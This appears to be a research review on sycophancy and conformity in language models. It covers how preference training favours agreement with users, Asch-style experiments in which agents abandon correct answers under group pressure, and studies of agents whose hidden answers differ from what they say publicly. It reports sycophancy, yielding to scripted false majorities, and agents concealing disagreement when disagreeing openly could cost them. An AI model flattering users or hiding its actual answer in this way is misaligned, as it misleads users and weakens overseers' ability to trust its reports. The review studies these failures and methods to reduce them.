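*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that influences a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. The paper gives the example of a hypothetical chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of benefit from reading about the grant and 20% gain twenty. Mentioning it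 adds an average of 3.2 units per user, but the response that mentions it still loses the comparison by 80 to 20, because a choice between two responses doesn't record how much the rater cares.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, the learned reward ranks responses by *Borda count*, a rule from voting theory. A response's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another response. This is majority rule when there are two responses, but with more, a compromise can beat the majority's favourite. If 51% of raters rank three answers A, C, B and the other 49% rank them C, B, A, then C wins, because everybody prefers it to B and nearly half prefer it to A.

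The ranking matches average benefit in some cases, such as when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone. They also say it could be dangerous for developers to simply follow whoever feels most strongly.

A group's size also affects how well a model reflects its preferences. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove in *MaxMin-RLHF* that a model trained on a single reward must fall short of what a group would want by some minimum amount, which grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the raters shrinks. They then trained reward models on choices by two groups of raters simulated by GPT-4. When the groups were equal in size, the reward model predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time. This fell to 49%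 when the first group was twice as large, and to 42%, worse than chance, when it was ten times as large. Accuracy for the majority stayed between 67% and 73%.

### Why preference training can increase agreement with the user

*Sycophancy* is agreeing with a user's stated view at the expense of accuracy. Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when preference training makes it worse. Their argument has four steps:

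1. A user's prompt states something false, and every response either agrees with it or corrects it.
2. Training reaches the optimum given above. Adding up that formula over all the agreeing responses shows that the odds of agreement change by a factor of M₁/M₀. Here M₁ is the average of exp(reward / β) over the reference model's agreeing responses, and M₀ is the same average over its correcting ones. Agreement becomes more common exactly when M₁ is larger.
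3. If training pressure is weak, meaning that β is large, only the average rewards matter. Agreement rises when agreeing responses have the higher average reward.
4. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters and data are unlimited, the gap in average reward equals the average log-odds with which raters prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one.

So a bias among raters towards agreement becomes a bias in the reward, which training then amplifies. The average log-odds can be negative even when raters favour agreement in most pairs. If they prefer the agreeing response by 55 to 45 in nine pairs out of ten and reject it by 99 to 1 in the tenth, the average is about −0.28, so weak training would reduce sycophancy. When the Bradley-Terry model fits badly, the conclusion still holds if the bias is large enough compared with the error.

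The theorem doesn't show that raters have this bias, but Shapira and colleagues cite earlier evidence that they do. They suggest that raters favor agreement because it feels supportive and because some raters share the user's mistake. They also tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a first reply, scoring 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses for each prompt. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Generating more responses and keeping the highest-scoring one made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on prompts where correction scored higher.

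This bias favours no side of a debate. The same model can agree with one user who calls a tax cut wise and another who calls it foolish. Someone with a minority view may therefore find the chatbot encouraging in private, but this doesn't help the view get heard in the group.

To fix this, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of agreeing responses, just large enough to keep agreement at the reference model's level. They prove that this changes the trained model as little as possible, but they have not tested whether it preserves the model's other abilities better than cruder penalties do. The method also needs software that can reliably detect agreement, which is difficult when a response agrees only through what it emphasises. The reference model may also already give in too easily. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) found in *Not Just RLHF* that base models yielded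 to wrong answers from other models at least as often as trained models did in 10 of 12 comparisons.

### Training methods that keep more of the spread

The simplest remedy that needs no retraining is to raise the *temperature*, a setting that makes improbable words more likely. But the setting affects every word, and Slocum and colleagues found that longer responses soon turned into nonsense. Other researchers have changed the training objective instead, mostly testing their methods on small open models rather than the much larger ones behind commercial chatbots.

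*Preference matching*, by Xiao and colleagues, replaces the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety. At the optimum, the probability of each output is proportional to exp(reward), so a 60 to 40 preference produces a 60 to 40 split of outputs, whatever the reference model favoured. The pure form of the method made OPT-1.3B produce unreadable text, because almost all strings of words are meaningless and the reward model had never learned to reject them. A second version applies the new term only to responses that are reasonably likely under the reference model. It reduced the divergence between the model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

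Slocum and colleagues keep the KL penalty but split it into two parts, so that developers can encourage variety without tying the model more closely to its starting point. Their method beat standard training by 10% on hard school mathematics problems when a model had 128 attempts. Standard training did better on easy and medium problems. Setting the variety term high enough to match the raters' split reduced quality, and the best results came from a compromise.

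Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which changes the reward model to give each response a range of possible scores. A wide range suggests that raters disagree for reasons that aren't recorded in the data. They tried the method on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version, the responses themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness ratings alone, 77% for harmlessness alone and 53% for the two combined. The method therefore detected the mixture without labels showing which quality each rater had judged.

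When each response was scored by the low end of its range, the reward model ranked the harmful response higher for 13% of prompts designed to elicit one, compared with 25% for a standard reward model. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. This scoring could work against minority views, though, because a response that some raters love and others hate would score below one that nobody minds.

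MaxMin-RLHF protects the worst-off group. Chakraborty and colleagues sort raters into groups by their choices, train a reward model for each group, and repeatedly improve the language model for whichever group it serves worst. In one test with Tulu2-7B, the minority's simulated raters preferred the result to the original model 60% of the time, compared with 45% after ordinary training on data that favoured the majority by ten to one. The majority's rate was also higher, at 57.5% compared with 55.1%, though the majority did slightly worse in a few other comparisons. Developers have to choose the number of groups in advance, and a view scattered across several groups gets no protection.

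Sorensen and colleagues start again from the base model and use a method called Spectrum Tuning to train it on many answers from the same source, such as one person's survey responses, so that it learns to reproduce a spread of answers. The resulting models matched known distributions better than base models in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in one, and they put over 90% of their probability on valid answers. On tasks with many right answers, the Gemma version gave an average of 40.5 different valid answers in 100 attempts, compared with 6.2 for the ordinary assistant. However, these models do worse than ordinary assistants on standard tests of ability and often fail to meet requirements such as a word limit.

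Other recent methods change the training data, the prompt or the reward. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) filters training responses to keep those that are good but rare, according to the survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026). The survey also lists Verbalized Sampling, which asks a model for several plausible responses and their probabilities. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome. This raises the reward for good but rare outcomes, and the model ends up producing outcomes in proportion to their original rewards.

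All of these methods need a target, and *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* argues that developers should state whose preferences define success. If the raters split 60 to 40 and the town splits 40 to 60, preference matching will reproduce the raters' split instead of the town's. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) trains on the measured distribution of people's values for each question instead of relying on a small pool of raters. That requires surveying the right people first, which is seldom possible when a dispute has just begun.

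## When agents give up their answer under pressure from a group

Training affects which answer a model starts with. In a multi-agent discussion, the model then reads other agents' answers and may drop its own, even when it was right. Researchers mostly study this with factual questions, because they can count each change from a right answer to a wrong one. Their results are about correct minority answers and apply less directly to minority opinions.

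### The standard experiment

Most of these studies adapt Asch's design, with lines of text in place of his accomplices. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, used these steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question alone.
2. The researchers drop the question if the model gets it wrong.
3. In a new session, with no record of its first answer, the model receives the same question along with the answers of seven "participants". All seven give the same wrong letter, without reasons.
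4. The model answers again, and the researchers record whether it gives the participants' letter.

The experiment measures a yielding rate, the share of initially correct answers that a model abandons for the wrong answer presented to it. The researchers wrote the answers of the seven fictional participants in advance, so the experiment leaves out the back-and-forth of a real discussion.

Soffer and colleagues tested 12 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The nine tasks included science questions, logic puzzles and a version of Asch's line test drawn with rows of equals signs. On average, the models yielded on 13.3% of the questions, well below the 36.8% for Asch's students. The comparison is loose because many of the models' questions were hard.

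Models differed widely in how often they yielded. Llama-3.2-3B yielded 40.8% of the time, and no other model exceeded 16.9%. On the eight tasks that Soffer and colleagues used to compare sizes, the two smallest models averaged 27.8%, the six with 7 to 14 billion parameters averaged 10.4%, and the four largest averaged 7.1%. Soffer and colleagues think size matters mainly because larger models solve more questions reliably. Models also tended to yield most on the tasks that were hardest for the other models. When models were instructed to reason before answering, the overall average fell from 13.3% to 6.7%.

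### Group labels

Soffer and colleagues then told each model which group it belonged to and put a group label beside each participant's answer. Yielding rose to 16.7% when the wrong majority came from the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when it came from another group. The same pattern is much stronger in people. In the 1990 experiment by Abrams and colleagues on which the study was based, conformity was 32% without groups, 58% with an in-group majority and 8% with an out-group majority.

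The most arbitrary label, a group colour, had the largest effect. Models assigned to "Group Blue" yielded to a Blue majority 16.4% of the time and to a Green majority 4.2% of the time. When the labels separated AI systems from humans, models yielded to an AI majority 17.4% of the time and to a human majority 11.8% of the time. The rate for human majorities was not reliably different from the rate without labels. Preference training may have taught the models to give weight to human input, or they may already treat unlabelled participants as human, so the label adds nothing.

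Models also yielded more often to participants presented as trustworthy. When the participants carried a safety credential and the model's own status went unmentioned, the rate of yielding rose to 19.6%, and it fell to 6.2% when the participants lacked the credential. A model cannot check a credential from inside a conversation, so any agent could gain influence by claiming one.

Reasoning removed most of these differences. With reasoning, models yielded to their own group 8.1% of the time and to another group 5.6% of the time, and neither rate was reliably different from 6.7%. Only the colour labels still had a small effect.

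### Whether the effect needs a group at all

Each prompt in this kind of experiment contains both a set of speakers and a repeated wrong answer, and either could change the model's answer. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) separated the two by deleting the speakers. They asked six open models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, questions from seven datasets. After a model answered, they left its answer in view, inserted some text and asked again. In the main test, the text was six lines asserting the model's most probable wrong answer. They counted every change from a right answer to a wrong one, which is a slightly broader measure than a yielding rate.

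| Text inserted before the second answer | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| Six lines asserting an option that does not exist | 15.2% |
| The wrong answer six times, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The wrong answer from six numbered people | 57.4% |
| The wrong answer from six named people, in a conversational style | 66.8% |
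| The wrong answer from a panel of experts | 79.4% |

Most of the effect remained when no speaker was given. Labeling the speakers as numbered people lowered the average rate across the six models but raised it for two of them. Rewording each of the six lines made almost no difference, so the models were not just reacting to identical sentences. Presenting the wrong answer as a retrieved reference document swayed the models about as much as the expert panel did.

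Repetition could also have an effect like that of agreement. In a test on two of the models, one unattributed line changed 91.6% of correct answers, while one named speaker changed 51.3%. Six unattributed lines changed 74.7%, and six named speakers changed 62.7%. Hu and Qu warn against counting agreement as independent support when agents share a model or have read the same web page, because they may all be repeating one piece of evidence. The models' explanations didn't help to reveal what had happened. When Hu and Qu asked for reasons after a change with no speaker present, 95% of the explanations contained arguments about the subject matter, and fewer than 2% mentioned any reconsideration.

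Some of the 66.5% is instability. When the six lines repeated the correct answer the model had just given, the models still abandoned it 25.7% of the time. Hu and Qu report that the effect persists when they hide the answer options, with a rate of 75.4%, but this was only 26.5 points higher than when they simply asked again, which alone changed almost half of the answers. A wrong assertion clearly has more effect than any of the neutral texts, but the difference is smaller than 66.5 points.

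Speakers still matter, however. In the colour experiment, changing only the labels on identical wrong answers reduced yielding from 16.4% to 4.2%. Both findings would make sense if a model treats a repeated answer as evidence and the label changes how much that evidence counts. This would be closer to what Deutsch and Gerard called informational influence than to a wish for approval. Soffer and colleagues did not run a version without speakers, so their data can't show how much of the 13.3% would remain.

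For similar-looking groups of unnamed people, Hu and Qu report a yielding rate of 57.4%, while Soffer and colleagues report 13.3%. Model size can't explain the gap, because Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B appear in both studies. Facing numbered people, they abandoned 77.8%, 60.9% and 48.5% of their correct answers in Hu and Qu's tests, but none yielded more than 16.9% of the time in the other study. The choice of wrong answer explains little, since models still yielded 60.7% of the time when it was picked at random and attributed to no one. A likelier reason is that Hu and Qu showed the model its first answer and asked again, which may make the text in between look like a correction. Soffer and colleagues started afresh and told the model to be "precise and confident". Nobody has tested these differences separately, but they mean that a yielding rate describes a model together with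 a particular prompt.

### Whether preference training is the cause

Some researchers think preference training makes models yield, because a model rewarded for agreeing with users will also agree with other agents. Kumarappan and Mujoo tested this by comparing base models with their trained versions. Each model read a question and the answers of three other models, which all argued briefly for the same wrong option. They tested four model families (Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen) and presented the answers in three ways. They included only questions on which both versions gave the right answer a probability above 80% when answering alone.

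The base models yielded at least as often as their trained versions in 10 of the 12 comparisons. Both exceptions were Mistral models. Qwen was the clearest case. When the wrong answers were placed in the part of the input that holds the model's own earlier replies, Qwen's base model yielded 92.0% of the time and its trained version 37.9%.

So a model can learn to yield from text prediction alone, perhaps because a claim that appears several times in a document usually helps predict what comes next. RLHF may still contribute, since the trained versions had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, and one stage could have reduced yielding while the other increased it. The result is also compatible with the argument by Shapira and colleagues, which is about agreeing with the user. Soffer and colleagues point out that raters reward a model for pleasing the person it is answering, not for pleasing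 other agents.

Kumarappan and Mujoo also looked for the layers where the model switches to the wrong answer. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers for every word. Llama-3.1-8B has 32. The researchers ran the same question with and without the wrong answers, copied the numbers at one layer from the run without them into the run with them, and checked whether the right answer returned. Copying at layers 10 to 12 had no effect, presumably because later layers could still pick up the wrong answer from the text. Copying at layer 16 restored most of the right answer's lost probability, and copying at layer 18 or later restored about 97%. The switch therefore happens mainly between layers 14 and 18, and it happened in the same layers in Mistral-7B.

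Within those layers, nearly all of the effect came from attention, the mechanism that carries information from one word to another. Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that pressure mostly suppresses the model's normal processing of the question. When they restored internal patterns that pressure had weakened, the wrong answer's probability fell by 15.6 points, compared with 2.3 points when they reversed the patterns that pressure had strengthened. But only 1.8 of the 15.6 points went to the right answer and the rest went to other wrong answers, so the model must have lost more than those patterns. The experiment also doesn't settle whether a model that yields has changed its private answer.

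### Whether one ally helps

Asch's subjects made far fewer errors when they had one truthful ally. Studies of language models have produced conflicting results on whether an ally helps a model as much.

| Study | Who was under pressure | Group | Yielding with no ally | Yielding with one correct ally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asch (1951) | College students | Accomplices in a room | 32% | 5.5% |
| Soffer and colleagues | 12 open models, 3 to 72 billion parameters | Seven participants giving bare letters | 13.3% | 14.1% |
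| Kumarappan and Mujoo | Llama-3.1-8B | Three models giving short arguments | 75.8% | 5.3% |

In Soffer and colleagues' study, having an ally made no reliable difference on average because the models moved in opposite directions. Five of the 12, all with 14 billion parameters or fewer, yielded more often when they had an ally. The four largest yielded slightly less often, by 0.6 to 3.5 points. As the researchers added allies, the large models improved steadily, while the smaller ones mostly kept yielding until the correct answers approached a majority. The smaller models seem to have responded more to the number of votes than to having company, which relieved the pressure on Asch's subjects.

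Group labels could make an ally counterproductive. An ally from the majority's own group changed nothing, but an ally from the other group strengthened the majority's existing effect. Yielding to an in-group majority rose from 16.7% to 21.4%, and yielding to an out-group majority fell from 7.6% to 5.2%. When one human gave the right answer against a wrong AI majority, yielding rose slightly, from 17.4% to 20.0%, which is the opposite of what anyone relying on a human reviewer to correct a group of agents would want.

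Kumarappan and Mujoo found that agents gave in to the group less often when one dissenter argued for the right answer. The rate fell by 54 to 73 percentage points, depending on which part of the input held the group's answers. The table shows the result when those answers were in the user's message. When the same text appeared as tool results, the rate fell from 98% to 44%.

The dissenter's arguments explain little of the gap between the two studies, because a dissenter who only stated the right answer had 80% to 90% of the full effect. Group size doesn't explain it either, because one dissenter still cut yielding from 78% to 20% with six other models in the user's message. And Llama-3.1-8B was among the 12 models for which Soffer and colleagues found no average benefit.

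The low starting rate is part of the explanation, since 13.3% can't fall by 54 points. Even so, an ally as effective as Asch's would have cut it to about 2%. The wording of the prompts probably matters too. Kumarappan and Mujoo's prompts for unanimous groups ended with a statement that everyone agreed. In a version with anonymous arguments, adding this statement raised yielding from 35.8% to 81.0%. A dissenter makes such a statement false, so the dissenter may help partly by removing a strong cue.

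The results also depend on how they measured yielding. They ended the prompt partway through a sentence, so that the next word had to be an answer letter. Instead of scoring a written reply, they classified the model's internal numbers as closer to the right or the wrong answer. With that ending, one dissenter in a group of four cut the rate of yielding from 80.3% to 12.8%. Without that ending, the rate fell from 68.0% to 36.3%.

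A larger study, Hussain and Nielbo's *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (2026), found an effect between these two. It tested 23 open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters and scored their written answers. One correct voice in an otherwise wrong group reduced yielding from 22.8% to 15.3% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. It reduced yielding from 54.8% to 46.0% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and from 71.0% to 54.9% on SimpleQA, which tests recall of facts. An ally usually helps, but these cuts of about a sixth to a third are far smaller than the one Asch found among his students. Given the number of models, they are probably the best general estimates for open models of this size.

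The ally also has to be right. Hussain and Nielbo tried a "devil's advocate" that broke the unanimity with a different wrong answer, and found almost no benefit. They cite a 1969 experiment with people in which Allen and Levine similarly found that a partner who shared the subject's own answer helped more reliably than one who disagreed with everybody. An agent instructed to object to everything is therefore unlikely to protect the agents that are right.

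### The cost of standing firm

A model that never yielded to a group would also never learn from it, so Hussain and Nielbo measured both how often a model kept a right answer when the group was unanimously wrong and how often it dropped a wrong answer when the group was unanimously right. They tried five instructions meant to make models less conformist. Every instruction that reliably helped models keep right answers also made them less likely to drop wrong ones. The strongest, which asked the model to reflect on its answer, kept an extra 7.9% of right answers on MMLU but lowered the rate at which the model adopted the group's right answer by 15.3 points. Hussain and Nielbo wrote one of the five instructions themselves to avoid this trade-off, but it had the same problem.

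Reasoning step by step worked better, but only where the model could derive the answer itself. On mathematics and physical science subjects, it raised the share of right answers kept from 70.7% to 77.9%, and the share of wrong answers corrected from 62.9% to 72.5%. On subjects that depend on recall, it did not reliably change either share. This suggests that reasoning helps by giving the model its own evidence, in the form of a derivation, which an instruction to be firm cannot provide. A database search might do the same for questions of fact, though Hussain and Nielbo did not test that.

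Instructions can also be too specific. Kumarappan and Mujoo's most effective instruction told the model to be sceptical of claims about what other models or sources had said. It cut yielding by 65 points when the wrong answer was attributed to named models, but by only 14 when the prompt just asserted that answer. Whether standing firm makes a group more accurate depends on how many members start out right.

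### What current commercial models do

All the studies above used open models, most of them small. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six commercial models in October 2026: GPT-6 Sol and Luna from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and 4 Argon from Google.

Their task was to fill the blank in each of ten sentences. They asked each model for a word 100 times to see how often it used each one. They then had the model choose from four words, first alone and then after one, two, five or ten invented participants had all chosen a word that the model seldom or never picked. They repeated each choice 100 times, so they could measure a shift in the model's preferences as well as an outright change of answer.

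All six models moved towards the group's choice, but how far depended on the word. With ten participants, the share of trials in which a model chose the group's word rose by an average of 49 percentage points if the model had often used that word itself. The rise was 30 points for an unused word with nearly the same meaning, 24 points for one with a partly similar meaning, and zero for one with a very different meaning. For example, when GPT-6 Sol was alone, it always chose "dread" over "anxiety" in a sentence about a student facing trigonometry problems. After five participants chose "anxiety", the model chose it too in 96 of 100 trials. It never switched to "excitement", however many participants chose that word.

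With ten participants, the shift for words the models had often used themselves ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. On average, going from five participants to ten made little difference.

Much of this switching is harmless, because "dread" and "anxiety" both fit the sentence. The models almost never switched to words with very different meanings, which are the closest match to the obviously wrong lines in Asch's experiments. The small models in Hu and Qu's study, by contrast, abandoned right answers for randomly chosen wrong ones nearly as often as for plausible ones. However, the tasks differ too much to compare the rates directly.

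The percentages from small open models probably don't carry over to frontier models. Hussain and Nielbo found that more accurate models yielded less, while size alone did not predict how much a model yielded. Across the 57 subjects in MMLU, models yielded much more often in those where their accuracy was low. A frontier model that answers nearly every exam question correctly should yield less on those exams, but it may still yield on questions at the edge of its ability. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou did not include an ally or a version without speakers, so their experiment can't show whether the findings on those conditions hold for frontier models.

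Their results are more worrying for questions of value than for questions of fact. The frontier models changed their answers most when they found several answers plausible, and a model may find several positions on a policy plausible, just as it finds several words plausible in a sentence. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou also suggest that a few agents could lead a model far from its first answer through a series of small, plausible steps. They did not test this, since every trial was a new conversation.

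## Whether agents that yield have changed their private answer

When an agent drops a right answer for the group's wrong one, its private answer may still differ from the majority's, which is *withholding*, or it may have changed too, which is *internalisation*. A secret ballot at the end of a discussion would recover withheld answers, but not answers that agents no longer give even in private.

### Asking again in private

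The simpler way to find out whether an agent that yields has changed its private answer is to ask for that answer in a hidden query. Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024), in *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, tried this on groups of five GPT-3.5 agents, each playing a person of a given nationality. The agents answered questions about international relations privately before and after discussing them. Some adopted another view in the discussion and returned to their own afterwards. But in debates, 15.6% of the final private opinions matched neither the agent's first answer nor anything anyone had said, so a gap between public and private answers can be noise.

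Small choices in the method also affect the result. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, asked for the public and private answers in two separate calls with nearly the same input. When they asked for both in one reply, some of the cases previously counted as internalisation were counted as withholding. Weaker models also changed their private answers in rounds with no dissent and no new evidence. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) forces an answer right after the agent reads its peers' messages and before it writes any reasoning, which separates the effect of reading from that of writing.

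A hidden query can show whether having an audience changes what a model writes, but it can't show what the model believes, because the promise that nobody will see the answer is also part of the prompt and can influence the answer.

### Reading the model's internal numbers

The other way is to look inside the model while it answers. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, did this with the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. At a model's last layer, a fixed matrix W converts a list of numbers into a score for every word or word fragment the model knows. Numbers from an earlier layer can't go straight through W, because the layers in between would still have transformed them. Gurnee and colleagues therefore measured how a small change at a given layer alters the numbers at the last one, and averaged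 this over 1,000 prompts. The average is a matrix J for each layer, and the reading of that layer's numbers h is:

reading = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here norm rescales the numbers and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The top words are those that the layer's contents would make the model more likely to produce, now or later, in an average context. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J.

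The lens is approximate and reads only single words or fragments. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the lens is most informative in the middle layers, roughly 38% to 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. A reading shows that a concept is active inside the model, but not whether the model is relying on it, rejecting it or just associating it with the question.

### The premise that nobody states

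Ni and Zou first tried to detect an agent's own multiple-choice letter at the moment it stated a different one. They tested the method on agents that a coordinator had ordered to report another letter, so they knew the two answers differed. In 1,000 cases, the method never ranked the agent's own letter first, so it was useless for finding hidden disagreement.

So they looked for a premise instead. For example, to complete the sentence "The capital city of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is", an agent has to get from the church to Spain and then to Madrid. The agent completes the sentence first alone, then again after three scripted peers have all said Rome. Nobody mentions Spain, so if "Spain" is readable just as the agent begins to say "Rome", the agent has worked it out for itself.

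Ni and Zou measured how often the premise ranked among the top 100 of more than 128,000 words and fragments, averaged over a set of layers, and subtracted the same figure for an unrelated control, such as another country. A score of 1 would mean that the premise always made the top 100 and the control never did. They used only facts that the model knew, and they chose the layers and wrote down their predictions before running the test questions. The Sagrada Familia example illustrates the test, but in three of the four models no agent yielded on a question about capitals. Most of the evidence comes from other kinds of question, such as which country a person was born in.

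| Model | Yielded, own first answer visible | Premise score | Yielded, first answer hidden | Premise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

The premise scores cover only the agents that yielded. The original premise was clearly readable in those agents for three models, but almost unreadable for Llama, which yielded most. The 0.85 score for Qwen3.5-4B rests on only 54 cases because that model seldom yielded.

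Ni and Zou then replaced the agent's first answer with a note that it had submitted one. This made Qwen3.5-4B yield on 89% of the questions, so its firmness had depended on seeing its first answer. The change also made the premise readable in Llama. The premise was readable even in agents that had not answered before hearing their peers, so it need not be left over from an opinion they had stated earlier. These agents could work out the first step towards the right answer from the question alone and still give the wrong answer.

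In the two Qwen models, the premise could also still affect the answer. When Ni and Zou added the lens's direction for the premise to the internal numbers of agents that had yielded, it restored the right answer in 41% of cases for the smaller model and 19% for the larger. Adding the direction for an unrelated premise restored it in 8% and 9%. They chose the best strength of the intervention after seeing the results, so these figures probably overstate the effect. The same intervention had no useful effect in Gemma or Llama.

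A low premise score is not evidence that an agent has changed its mind, so Llama's 0.03 doesn't show that it did. When a coordinator ordered agents to give a wrong answer, the score fell to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and to 0.04 or less in the other models, although nobody had tried to persuade them. The scores also depend on the generous cut-off. If only the top 10 words count, Qwen3.5-4B's score is 0.12 and the others' are zero.

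The readings also did not produce better decisions. Ni and Zou let three copies of each model debate freely and used the lens to infer a hidden vote for each agent. In the first round after the agents saw one another's answers, all four models showed the same result: the most common stated answer was right at least as often as the most common hidden vote.

### When a few agents keep repeating a falsehood

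*Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports the reverse pattern. In the experiment, ten copies of a model discussed a factual question, such as who wrote *The Kraken Wakes*, in a chatroom for 16 rounds. In some runs, one or three of the agents had instructions to keep arguing for the same false answer, in this case Muriel Spark instead of John Wyndham. The ordinary agents received only a persona, such as "teacher", and an instruction to talk naturally, with no warning about the others. After every round they answered the question in a hidden query. Another model labelled each of their chat messages as endorsing, rejecting, hedging on or ignoring the false claim.

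When nobody argued for the false answer, an average of 0.6% of ordinary agents finished with it across six models, most of them small or inexpensive. One advocate raised the average to 44.8%, and three raised it to 60.5%.

With three advocates, ordinary agents gave the false answer privately in 51.6% of turns after an advocate had spoken, but endorsed it in the chat in only 19.7%. In one discussion of where the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born, an agent called Grace privately gave the false answer, "Orchies", both before and after a round. In the chat, Grace only remarked on how many of the others had come across Amsterdam, the right answer, and asked about the discrepancy.

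Agents whose private answer was still right rejected the falsehood in 61.9% of their turns. In the rest, they mostly hedged or ignored it, and they rarely endorsed it. Agents that publicly endorsed the falsehood were also more likely to adopt it privately. Among agents that began a round with the right answer and spoke first in it, 27.8% of those that endorsed the falsehood had the false answer as their private answer afterwards, compared with 1.8% of those that rejected it. Endorsing the claim may have caused the change, or agents that were already wavering may have been more likely both to endorse it and to change their answer.

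The hidden query told agents to answer from their knowledge "and what was discussed", so they may just have been reporting the discussion. Huang and colleagues returned to a sample of the saved conversations and instead asked each agent what it believed. The share of false answers at the end fell only from 58.8% to 53.1%. Hiding which earlier messages were the agent's own made almost no difference, so the agents weren't merely trying to stay consistent with what they had said earlier.

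Another explanation is harder to rule out: agents must answer the query, but in the chat they are invited to ask follow-up questions or share whatever comes to mind. Huang and colleagues point out that the chat format can't explain everything, because agents with the true answer rejected the claim in 61.9% of turns, while agents with the false answer endorsed it in only 34.3%. But an agent that disagrees with a claim has something to say about it, while one that agrees may have nothing to add. This difference, rather than concealment, probably explains some of the gap between 51.6% and 19.7%. The change in private answers doesn't depend on how anyone scored the chat.

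### Agents with a reason to keep quiet

*Pluralistic ignorance* occurs when most members of a group privately reject a norm but go along with it because each thinks the others accept it. YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, tried to produce it with groups of 20 agents and 100 invented scenarios. In one, a neighbourhood association wants to phase out petrol leaf blowers. The prompt gives 16 of the agents a private belief against the policy, tells them that most neighbours seem to support it, and sets them the goal of "fitting in". Across eight models, 64% to 94% of these agents went along with the policy in the discussion.

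Much of this could be obedience to the goal in the prompt. When YS removed both the goal and the statement about other people's views, the range was still 52% to 92%. But YS does not list the prompts' separate line of context among the parts removed. In the leaf-blower scenario, that line warns that opposing the plan could look anti-environment.

The measurements are also weaker than the title suggests. YS counted neutral statements as conforming. The private query about the policy came before the discussion, so it can't show whether agents still held their view afterwards. It mostly confirmed that they could repeat the belief in their prompt. After the discussion, YS asked agents of three models what share of members privately opposed the policy. The true figure was 80%, but the average estimates were 66%, 49% and 42%, so the agents had evidently mistaken silent members for supporters.

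*What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner test of social pressure. Two agents discussed a decision, such as whether to submit a manuscript, and gave both a public and an off-the-record answer at every turn. The prompts never told them to agree. In the baseline, the two answers from the agent under study differed about 3% of the time. When the prompt gave that agent something to lose by disagreeing openly, for example because it depended on the other agent's support, the figure rose to roughly 40%. Among the leading models of early 2026, it ranged from 9% for Claude Opus 4.6 to over 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

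### Majorities, minorities and other explanations

Huang and colleagues relate their result to Moscovici's conversion theory, in which majorities win public agreement and firm minorities change private judgments. The studies roughly fit this theory. Ni and Zou's agents faced unanimous peers and YS's faced what looked like a settled norm, while Huang's faced three persistent advocates in a group of ten.

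However, majorities can also change agents' private answers. Mansuri and colleagues gave panels of five agents a hidden-profile task and tracked private answers in nine models. In models that reason before answering, agents often changed both their private and public answers to match the majority's. This was often a reasonable response to what the agents could see, since the visible evidence usually favoured the majority's answer.

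The effect that Huang and colleagues found also doesn't seem to require the advocate to be in a minority. When they paired one advocate with one ordinary agent, the ordinary agent ended with the false answer in 45.6% of cases. On the same questions, one advocate among ten agents converted 39.3% of the others. The effect is just as strong without a majority, which is hard to explain with a theory about how people consider a lone dissenter's reasons.

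*Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026) also found that a persistent biased minority shifted neutral agents. But those agents adopted the minority's way of arguing more than its position, which is hard to reconcile with agents changing their private answers while hardly changing what they say.

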